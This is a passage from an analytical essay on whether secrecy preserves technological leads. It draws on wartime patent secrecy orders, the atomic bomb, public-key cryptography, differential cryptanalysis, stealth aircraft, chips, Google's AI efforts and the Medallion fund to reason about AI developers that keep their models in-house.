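Among firms under secrecy orders, those with a government research contract show no detectable damage, while those without one often left the field. A firm under an order could profit from its invention only by using it internally, unless the government was a customer. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose their contractors and probably chose capable ones. It still fits the idea that an owner can afford secrecy if it has another source of money.

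Gross also tested whether secrecy kept inventions off the market. He took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed Du Pont's sales by a few years. The catalogues cover only one company, though, and another may have sold a substitute in the meantime.

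### What secrecy did to later inventions

Secrecy also affects people who would have built on the invention. Citations from later patents can help measure this effect, but directly comparing secret patents with open ones is misleading because officials picked out the important inventions. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for months. For each filing year, he measured the citation gap between secret and open patents in the same class, then looked at how the gap changed across filing years.

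Among owners without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than open ones ever to be cited. For filings from 1945, the gap was 13 points more favourable to the secret patents. About 86% of all patents in this comparison were eventually cited, so the difference is noticeable but limited. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed and left open, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference, rather than whatever drew the officials' attention. He found none for contractors either, which may be because they could ask permission to share their inventions. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three to four years after the original, and the effect then faded, so inventors lost only a few years of follow-on work.

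His citation records start in 1947, so they miss the war years. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied later secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and could follow inventions while the orders were in force. They began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers studied the older patents on which the secret ones had built. Suppose a radar design from 1980 leads to an improvement in 1985. If the improvement is public, other engineers can see it and develop both designs further, so keeping it secret should reduce new work based on the 1980 design. The researchers matched each older patent behind a secret invention with older patents behind public inventions. The matched patents had the same technical class,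 application year, owner location (the United States or abroad) and number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order. Matching left 1,313 patents behind secret inventions and 3,176 behind public ones.

While a secrecy order was in force, the rate of follow-on inventions was 40% lower than in the matched group. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, though one year was the most common length. The rate remained lower after the order ended. De Rassenfosse and colleagues got consistent results when they measured follow-on work by the similarity of patent texts. They also checked whether defence firms had just stopped applying for patents, and found a similar decline among firms outside defence. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, but the check on firms outside defence addresses the most obvious one.

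This result favors a company that withholds its technology, because others would have done much of the missing work. If rivals produced follow-on inventions at a 40% lower rate, a year's worth would take them 20 months. That calculation assumes they have no other route to the same capability. Citations trace one line of development, so the count may miss a competitor that reaches the same goal by a different method. The leader also loses, because some of the missing inventions would have been improvements it could have used.

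The secrecy orders also went much further than a decision not to sell, because they forbade people to publish or discuss the inventions, with up to two years in prison for violations. Gross found signs that people obeyed. Technical words that first appeared in secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than other new words were until 1945, when their use jumped. This shows that the inventions stayed out of public writing, though a competitor or a foreign government could have known about them without publishing anything. An AI developer that withholds a model while its researchers publish papers and change jobs should expect weaker protection than these orders gave.

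### One dominant technology, and research that speeds itself up

Mansfield's 48 products came more or less at random from those large firms had recently introduced, and the secrecy-order averages cover thousands of inventions. Few of these products and inventions could have decided the future of a whole industry. Rivals would spend far more to learn about a technology that could, so its details might leak in less than the typical year. It might also depend on more know-how and equipment than a typical product, which would make it slower to copy even after the details leaked. We can't tell from averages over ordinary inventions which effect is larger.

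The studies also treat the invention as separate from the research that produced it. A new plastic doesn't speed up the search for the next plastic, but a capable AI model may help develop the next model. Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes a skilled team 12 months. At Mansfield's average ratio, an imitator that knows the details needs 8.4 months. If the leader's model doubles the speed of its research, the leader finishes in 6 months, while an imitator without the model still needs 8.4. Imitation is now slower than invention, and the rival falls another 2.4 months behind with each project it copies, even if it learns the details at once.

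If the rival obtains an equally good model, its time falls to 4.2 months and it gains on the leader again. Mansfield measured how quickly knowledge of how a product or process works leaks out. For a leader whose model does much of its research, how soon a rival has an equally useful model matters more, whether the rival gets it by theft, distillation or its own work.

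## Whether secret state programmes kept others from catching up

The wartime secrecy orders applied to inventors who would otherwise have patented and published their work. A state can also set out to build something in secret, pay for it from taxes and never look for a customer. The United States did this with the atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft, and Britain did it with public-key cryptography, which now underlies most of the protocols that secure internet traffic. Differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method, is a partial exception because it came out of work that IBM had begun for a bank. Outsiders took between two years and several decades to catch up with these programmes, and spying clearly shortened the lead in only one case.

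### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs. Most of the effort went into producing material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. One such material, uranium-235, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes a large industry. The other is plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. The project had no customers and depended on government funding, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, worried that Congress would find out about its enormous budget and cut off the money.

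The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts the American effort to build the bomb at three and a half years. Soviet physicists had started on the theory during the war. But the full-scale Soviet programme began only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the project. The Soviet Union therefore took about half a year longer to copy the bomb than the Americans took to invent it, whereas the imitators Mansfield studied took about 70% as long as the innovator on average. No country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

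The Soviet Union was this slow despite a great deal of help from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, explained how to set off a bomb by using explosives to squeeze its core, a method called implosion. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. A second spy delivered the same design, which reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trick. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material altogether, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Groves's security staff read letters and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*

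The US government also gave some of the secret away. On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, it released an official history called the Smyth Report, which left out many details but showed the scale of the effort and which ways of making bomb material had worked. Groves thought rivals would soon get the outline from newspapers anyway, and he wanted to make clear what former employees could and couldn't discuss. His critics thought the outline was the valuable part, since anyone using the right method would work out the details. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of new recruits. They also read it closely. The Americans had cut a sentence about by-products that nearly stopped their reactors from working from the second edition, but the Russian translation included it despite following that edition.

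Soviet scientists could use all this because they were already good. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, judged Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 to be as advanced as any other country's. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a network of nuclear laboratories that the state had built up since the early 1920s, including one with Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Once the bomb became a priority, the state could assign almost unlimited labour to it, including prisoners. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on it.

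Holloway reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. If so, spying cut two or three years from a lead that would otherwise have lasted six or seven. This estimate is a historian's judgement, and spying may have saved less time than that because Soviet scientists had to check the stolen data. The effect of the Smyth Report is even harder to estimate, since the Soviet programme also had stolen papers to fill the report's gaps.

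The bombing of Hiroshima may have mattered more than either, because it showed America's rivals that such a project could succeed. Soviet leaders already had accurate reports about the American project but did little about them. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the Americans had planted them to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked.

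Groves also tried to deny rivals the raw material. An Allied trust he controlled held 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin thinks this slowed the Soviet project significantly. But the ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen implosion design showed how to turn plutonium into a bomb. Without that design, the Soviet Union might have had to separate uranium-235 from poor ore, which would have been slower and more expensive. Uranium also turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because it had few uses.

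American officials overestimated their lead. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. An intelligence estimate of October 1946, quoted in a CIA history, gave a date between 1950 and 1953. In September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, the agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Gordin found that people with more access to American secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been, but he didn't allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the civilian economy to it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its lead by the difficulty of its own work without considering how much its rivals were prepared to spend.

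The American lead in usable weapons lasted longer than the American monopoly on the bomb. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, it had no significant arsenal, while the United States already had 56 bombs by 1948.

### Public-key cryptography

Traditionally, two people who want to exchange secret messages must first agree on a secret key and find a safe way to deliver it. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different key secret for decrypting them.

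A related method lets two people create a shared secret over a line that others can hear. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The first person secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The first then divides 19⁶ by 23, the second divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2. That number is their shared secret, and neither of them sent it. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer has no known practical way of finding the secret.

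James Ellis proposed encryption without a shared secret key in January 1970 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His scheme proved that the idea was possible but was thoroughly impractical, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. His colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical version in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way to create a shared secret in 1974. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and their own key-exchange method in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's version.

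GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that both sides invented public-key cryptography in parallel. The secrecy held almost perfectly. When GCHQ began to publish its papers in December 1997, the cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list that he had heard intelligence people use their term for public-key cryptography, "non-secret encryption", but he still treated the papers' contents as news (Blaze 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). GCHQ had kept its work secret for nearly 28 years, but for the last 21 of them the idea was already public and the only secret left was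 that GCHQ had found it first.

Britain doesn't seem to have gained much from its head start in public-key cryptography. The commercial systems that followed grew out of the American papers, and an O'Reilly history of the field concludes that the secrecy of intelligence work put the inventors at a disadvantage. The method is most valuable to people who have never met, such as an online shop and its customers, and less necessary for an agency that can send keys by courier. GCHQ may have used it internally in ways it still hasn't disclosed, so the gain could be larger than it looks.

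GCHQ kept the work secret to avoid revealing how closely it was working with the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*, which introduces an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist. Protecting a technical lead wasn't the main purpose of the secrecy.

### Differential cryptanalysis

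In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. This led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 his team at IBM had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to withstand it.

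The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes inside the cipher. DES combines the message with the key one bit at a time, writing 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they don't. The messages 1101 and 1001 differ only in the second bit. A key of 0110 turns them into 1011 and 1111, which still differ only in the second bit. The key changes both messages but not the difference between them, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

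DES next looks the bits up in scrambling tables, which can leak information. Each table has 16 possible output differences. If all were equally likely, each would occur for 2 of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference. In one example from Coppersmith, an output difference occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker can chain likely differences like this one through all the rounds of the cipher and eventually work out the key.

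IBM's designers made sure that no output difference occurred for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, a one-in-four chance. They also arranged the cipher so that an attacker's chosen difference would have to pass through many tables. If we treat the tables as independent, a chain through ten of them works at most about once in a million tries. The best attack Coppersmith describes needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical.

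IBM published the whole DES cipher but did not explain why it had designed it that way. After talks with the NSA, it accepted that an explanation would reveal an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken the American advantage over other countries. Its silence led many people to suspect that DES contained a hidden weakness. IBM was more like an AI developer that sells access to a model but hides its training methods than one that withholds the model.

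Outsiders found differential cryptanalysis about 14 to 16 years after IBM. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method that year, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, shortly before their papers came out. In their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir say that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. They add that the book was about to go to the publisher when Coppersmith told them what IBM had known.

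Several people arrived at the method within about two years, after more than a decade in which nobody had published it. The most likely explanation is that few people outside governments and IBM studied ciphers seriously in the 1970s, and many more did by the late 1980s. Publishing DES helped them somewhat, because researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from the finished tables. But the attack itself stayed secret until outside researchers found it on their own. The NSA could have used it against foreign ciphers in the meantime, but whether it did isn't public.

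### Stealth aircraft

The F-117 was the first operational aircraft designed chiefly to escape radar. Its flat panels, set at odd angles, scatter radar beams away from their source, and its coating absorbs much of what remains. The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid the aircraft maker Lockheed for a small demonstrator, which first flew on 1 December 1977 (Ponder, *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*).

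The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981 and became operational in October 1983. The Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until November 1988, more than seven years after that first flight, and outsiders first saw it up close in April 1990. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) puts the cost at $6.56 billion of public money for 59 aircraft.

Lockheed took many of the plane's parts from other aircraft, including the brakes of a business jet and the navigation system of a B-52 bomber. The secrets were mostly in the plane's shape and materials. Protecting them was inconvenient for the Air Force, which flew the planes only at night and carried staff to a remote base in Nevada every week on a chartered airliner. The crews still learned from using the plane. By 1990 mission reliability had improved by 48% and the maintenance needed per flight hour by 69%, so in this case the owner could improve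 its technology without outside users.

The American lead continued after official acknowledgement. Three decades later, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) judged that China was still struggling to produce fighters that could rival American ones. Spying had not closed the gap either. *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (The Aviationist, 2023) discusses Chinese computer intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and argues that a few stolen designs would hardly let a country build an equally advanced aircraft.

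Gilli and Gilli explain this by the growing complexity of weapons. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but modern fighters are so much more complicated that copying them no longer saves time or money. Copying is difficult partly because engineers pick up some know-how through practice and never write it down. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

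Thirty years doesn't measure how long China needed to copy the F-117, though, because its J-20 fighter competes with newer American aircraft such as the F-22, and the United States kept spending on the next generation while China tried to catch up. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on work by Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer, who finds that China invested heavily in air defences as well as in its own stealth aircraft. If a country can defend against stealth aircraft, it has less need to copy them. Ecklebe also thinks that Chinese assessments of American stealth often differ from how it works, which suggests that some of the technology is still secret.

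### Why some leads lasted longer

| Technology | Who paid | How long the lead lasted | What ended it | Spying, independent work and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The United States, with Britain and Canada | 4 years to the first Soviet test | An all-out Soviet programme | Spying saved perhaps 2–3 years. Hiroshima and the Smyth Report also helped, and Soviet physics was already strong. |
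| Public-key cryptography | Britain | 2–6 years, depending on the method | American publications of 1976–77 | Independent discovery. GCHQ disclosed its work 21 years after the lead had ended. |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, which began the work for a bank | About 14–16 years | Academic publications around 1990 | Independent discovery. The published cipher gave away some design rules but not the attack. |
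| Stealth aircraft | The United States | More than 30 years over China | China had not caught up by 2019 | Spying and official disclosure did not close the gap. |

A few good mathematicians could rediscover public-key cryptography with pencil and paper, so GCHQ's secrecy did little to keep others from catching up. The atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft required large industries, and the bomb also required uranium, which the United States had largely bought up. These obstacles remained even after the designs leaked.

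How long rivals took to catch up depended on more than how hard the technology was to reproduce. The atomic bomb was by far the hardest of the four, yet the Soviet Union reproduced it in four years, while differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for more than a decade although rediscovering it took very few resources. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and Stalin was ready to spend almost anything to get one. Few people had a reason to look for IBM's new way of attacking ciphers, because hardly anyone knew it existed. An AI developer that keeps quiet about its best model might gain time in the same way, but only against rivals that aren't already searching for the same improvements, and many already are.

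A frontier model combines both kinds of technology. Its training methods may include ideas that outsiders could rediscover as Diffie and Hellman did, while the chips and data centres are expensive, like the uranium plants. But unlike anything in the table, a finished model can be stolen whole by copying its parameters. The thief then needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who stole the drawings of a bomb or an aircraft still had to find someone to build it. Unwritten know-how would still help the original developer build the next model, but it would do little to stop a thief from using this one.

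These programmes are also a poor guide to competition between a company that keeps its best systems to itself and companies that sell theirs. In the races to build the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, the rivals were also states and depended on customers no more than the leader did. Nobody overtook the United States by earning money from customers it had turned away. In cryptography, the outsiders needed so little money that revenue hardly mattered.

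### Missing secrets and forgotten failures

Historians can only study secrets that someone has revealed, so the most successful ones may be missing from the record. The Pentagon chose when to acknowledge the F-117. GCHQ chose when to publish its work on public key cryptography, and it released some papers much later than others. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Coppersmith explained IBM's design only after other people had published the attack.

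Secret leads in cryptography may typically last longer than the known cases suggest, because historians can count only the leads that have been disclosed. Suppose an agency has ten secret techniques. Outsiders rediscover three of them after an average of ten years, and the agency then admits that it had them first. The other seven are still secret after forty years. A historian would know about only the three and conclude that such leads last ten years.

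Spying also leaves gaps in the record. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reports that the spy Oscar Seborer stayed hidden for 70 years. Soviet archives were largely closed until the late 1980s, so earlier accounts of the Soviet bomb relied heavily on American evidence. A lead that seems to have ended through independent discovery might have ended through undetected theft.

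Failed programmes bias the record the other way. Germany also tried to build an atomic bomb during the war, in secret and with state money, and failed. People remember that attempt because the Americans succeeded. A secret programme that fails at something less famous can disappear with no public account of what it cost or why it stopped, and its sponsors have good reason to keep it that way.

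## Whether closed owners kept pace without outside customers

None of the rivals in the races to build the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft earned research money from customers. In computer chips, however, firms with large civilian markets were improving the same technology as military programmes and the Soviet state industry. An owner in that situation can keep every secret and still fall behind, because selling helps its rivals improve faster. Google and the investment firm Renaissance Technologies are more recent examples of owners that used a technology themselves for years before selling it, or never sold it at all.

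### Integrated circuits

The American chip industry began with a monopolist, AT&T, that decided not to keep its technology to itself. AT&T ran most of the US telephone network. In 1947 its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, a small electronic switch that can also amplify a signal, while looking for better ways to route calls. AT&T had plenty of money for research, but its lead was short. A group at Purdue University was probably only six months from the same discovery, according to an account quoted by Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*.

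AT&T licensed the transistor cheaply and taught other firms how to make it. The US government had sued AT&T under antitrust law in 1949, so the company had good reason not to look greedy. Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, thinks AT&T also expected its telephone business to gain from other firms' improvements. He quotes one of its vice presidents: "we couldn't keep it to ourselves and we couldn't make all the technical contributions". Outsiders made many of them. Texas Instruments produced the first commercially successful transistor in 1954, and the start-up Fairchild developed the planar process, which builds circuits up in layers on flat silicon and became the basis of all chipmaking. AT&T asked for licences to other firms' patents in return for its own, which gave it access to virtually every important advance in the industry.

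An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without government money, but private buyers were sceptical, and IBM decided against using integrated circuits in its next line of computers. The US government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The economist John Tilton published the figures below in 1971. Slomovic notes in *Anteing Up* (1988) that Tilton's government figures for the first three years are estimates.

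| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Shipments to US government ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government paid enough for the early circuits to make the investment worthwhile, and its large orders let manufacturers learn by producing. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that the cost of making early semiconductors fell by 20–30% each time total output doubled. The table is consistent with that estimate. Dividing the value of shipments by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Total output since the start of 1962 doubled between eleven and twelve times over the period, and the price fell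 by about 23% per doubling.

Lower prices then brought in civilian buyers. Electronics reported in May 1964 that Fairchild had cut the price of some circuits from $25 to $5. The industrial versions differed from the military ones only in working over a narrower range of temperatures. By November 1965 prices had fallen from more than $100 to about a dollar for some industrial circuits, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Computer makers accounted for 44% of American sales by 1969, according to figures that Mowery reproduces. Those figures put the government's share in 1965 at 55%, well below Tilton's 72%, but they show the same decline.

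Government purchases of chips grew nearly thirtyfold in six years, but civilian purchases grew faster and overtook them in 1967. Manufacturers then designed for the larger market. The armed forces wanted chips that could survive heat and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Few commercial firms found these terms attractive. By the 1970s military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, although the military had paid for much of the early learning.

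With the integrated circuit, the government was a large customer losing influence. It never owned the technology and couldn't have withheld it. The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which the Defense Department started around 1980 to close the gap, was more like a closed technology. The department restricted commercial use of both the chips and the new methods of making them so that the Soviet Union could not copy them. It had budgeted about $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million.

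The programme did well in the laboratory. Slomovic reports that its first phase achieved the planned fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips of the time. In 1988 IBM announced a working chip from a phase that called for half-micron features (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Intel, which had refused to take part, was preparing a processor with one-micron features at its own expense. But the programme's chips were by then going into only one aircraft, a version of the F-111. Managers of weapons projects didn't want to risk untried parts, and the chips were still expensive. Some manufacturers thought only commercial sales could bring the price down far enough for wide use.

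Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) agrees that it produced no major advances, but credits it with pushing American chipmakers towards long-term research. Secrecy rules slowed adoption, but cautious weapons managers would have slowed it anyway.

Running its own chip plants did not solve the military's problem either. *Defense Microelectronics*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a plant that closed because it could not cover its costs without money from the Trident missile programme. A second plant, which made classified circuits, was due to close in 2006 because the next generation of circuits would cost too much to produce. The government arranged for a commercial supplier to make classified circuits as well. The United States could have paid for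 a chip plant, but a commercial supplier could spread the cost across many other customers.

### Soviet microelectronics

The Soviet state also paid for a chip industry, centred on the new city of Zelenograd near Moscow. The industry had secure funding and a large military customer, but only a weak civilian market. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, the historian Chris Miller argues that chipmaking needs enormous scale, which pays for more research, and that the "vast civilian market" gave American firms this scale. He also cites American firms' suppliers and workers abroad, and the Soviet policy, from the start, of copying American technology.

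Chip makers keep improving their chips while a rival copies them. Langlois reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 10 to 4,000 in the industry's first decade. If that growth was steady, a perfect copy that took three years to make would have had about a sixth as many transistors as the newest American chip when it was finished. The Soviet Union could therefore have had excellent spies and still remained behind. The CIA also made copying harder by ensuring that many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty.

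Copying may have been partly a response to the lack of customers, but the Soviet lag has other explanations. A commentary in Asia Times (2022) blames Western export controls of the 1980s for Russia's failure in microelectronics. Those controls probably made the failure worse, but Miller describes a Soviet industry that was already behind and copying before then. Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* (2010) that changes to earlier export controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. Copying and export controls are therefore difficult to treat as separate causes.

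Central planning may also explain the Soviet lag. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, an American study of Soviet technology policy, argues that imported technology matters in the long run only if the recipient can spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it. A civilian market would help a country do this, but so would freer movement of ideas. Mowery notes that the US military deliberately circulated technical information about early computers among companies and universities, while the Soviet military did not.

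Comparisons with other countries help a little to separate these causes. Western European countries had market economies and faced no Western embargo, yet they also fell behind the United States in chips. A study that Mowery quotes attributes this partly to smaller government programmes that focused more on research than on development. Japanese firms had little military demand but sold huge quantities of consumer electronics, and they took a large share of the world chip market by the 1980s. This suggests that the lack of civilian customers held the Soviet Union back, and that planning was not the only obstacle. But planning was also one reason the Soviet civilian market was so weak, so we can't tell from this evidence how much each contributed.

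### Google's conversational models

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. It didn't release the model to the public, citing the risk of false or offensive answers. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of registered users try a restricted version. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In February 2023 Google announced a competitor called Bard, based on a smaller version of LaMDA. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March, 22 months after it first demonstrated LaMDA.

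Because of the delay, Google missed the chance to be the first company most people associated with conversational AI. OpenAI gained those users and the chance to learn from their conversations. Google also lost Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its conversational models and wanted to release them. They left in 2021 and founded a start-up, Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought both back as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

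Google kept most of what it needed to recover, including a large research staff, its own data centres, a search engine used by billions of people, and the advertising income from it. It released its first Gemini model in December 2023. According to Axios, it took the lead from OpenAI after the autumn of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT appeared, but didn't hold it for long. A start-up that had fallen as far behind might have run out of money before it could catch up.

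LaMDA is a poor test of secrecy because Google had published many of the ideas behind it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design that ChatGPT's models also use, in 2017, and published a paper on LaMDA itself in January 2022. Competitors could learn from this research while Google earned nothing from the product. LaMDA was also not good enough at programming or research to speed up work on its successor, so Google gave up the benefits of selling it without getting the main benefit expected from using it internally.

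### Google's own chips

Google did much better with Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designed for running AI models. In 2013 its engineers worked out that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, the company might need to double the computing capacity of its data centres. They expected a specialised chip to do the work for much less money. Google was using TPUs by 2015, announced them in 2016 and began renting them to outside customers in 2018. Its engineers reported in 2017 that the first TPU ran Google's models about 15 to 30 times as fast as the conventional processors and graphics chips the company was using at the time. Google made that measurement itself, but it went on to build many more generations of TPUs, which suggests the savings were real.

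Google's TPUs could pay for themselves without outside buyers because Google used them heavily in search, translation and other services. Advertising revenue covered the cost of designing them. Contract manufacturers make the chips with equipment and methods that they also use for other customers, so Google shared the cost of chipmaking and could keep its design private while benefiting from the scale of the world chip market. The military plants and Zelenograd did not benefit from that scale.

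Keeping the TPU in-house did not give Google a monopoly on fast AI chips. Nvidia meanwhile sold graphics chips to everyone, and its chips and software became the industry's usual choice. Google has kept buying Nvidia's chips, partly because its cloud customers want them. Some of the TPU's engineers left and founded the chip company Groq in 2016. Google's decision to rent out TPUs suggests it eventually expected to gain more from outside customers than it would lose by helping competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic, a direct competitor in AI models, agreed to use up to a million TPUs.

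### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses computers to find patterns in market prices and trade on them. It has never sold its best methods. Its Medallion fund began trading in 1988 and stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993. By the end of 2005 the firm had returned the remaining outsiders' money, and the fund has since been mainly for current and former employees. Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts Medallion's average return at 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and its total trading profit at more than $100 billion.

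Medallion could do without customers because using its methods made money directly. The profits paid for more researchers, data and computers, and employees could invest in the fund, which gave them a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. Two researchers still left for a competing firm in 2003, and Renaissance sued, accusing them of taking its secrets. Medallion's returns remained very high afterwards, so either the leak was small or the firm kept finding new patterns faster than others could use the old ones.

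Renaissance's Medallion fund could not grow indefinitely, however. A large purchase pushes up the price of what the fund is buying, which reduces the profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund earns 60% a year on a very small sum, and that each extra $1 billion lowers the return on all its money by three percentage points. With $5 billion it earns 45%, or $2.25 billion. With $10 billion it earns 30%, or $3 billion. With $15 billion it earns only 15%, and the profit falls back to $2.25 billion. Renaissance regularly paid out profits to keep Medallion at around $10 billion. When it wanted to manage more money for outsiders, it opened separate funds with different strategies, which have done much worse.

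This limit matters for an AI developer that hopes to fund itself with trading profits. Medallion took three decades to earn $100 billion, which would last less than six years at the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A better model might find more trading opportunities, but its trades would still move prices.

Medallion's survival is also exceptional. Long-Term Capital Management, another fund that guarded its methods, returned much of its outside investors' money at the end of 1997. By then other traders were making similar trades. When those trades began losing money in 1998, the fund and the other traders all tried to sell at the same time, and the fund lost most of its capital.

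### Paying for research and keeping up

In-house use lasted where it paid for itself, as at Renaissance, or where another business funded it, as at Google. Outside funding was not always enough, though. The Soviet state and the US Defense Department could both pay for chips, but both fell behind firms that sold them. The Defense Department did keep a long lead in stealth aircraft, most likely because stealth aircraft had no civilian market, whereas chipmakers had a huge one and made their chips better and cheaper by serving it. A well-funded owner can still fall behind if its competitors' customers help them in ways that money can't easily replace.

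AI developers have competitors with many customers, so their position looks more like that of the military chip programmes. But chips became cheaper largely through repeated production, and it isn't clear that progress in AI research depends on customers as much. A developer with enough computing power for its experiments may get the improvements it needs without serving the public, as Google did with TPUs. If it needs to learn from outside users, it is in more danger of falling behind.

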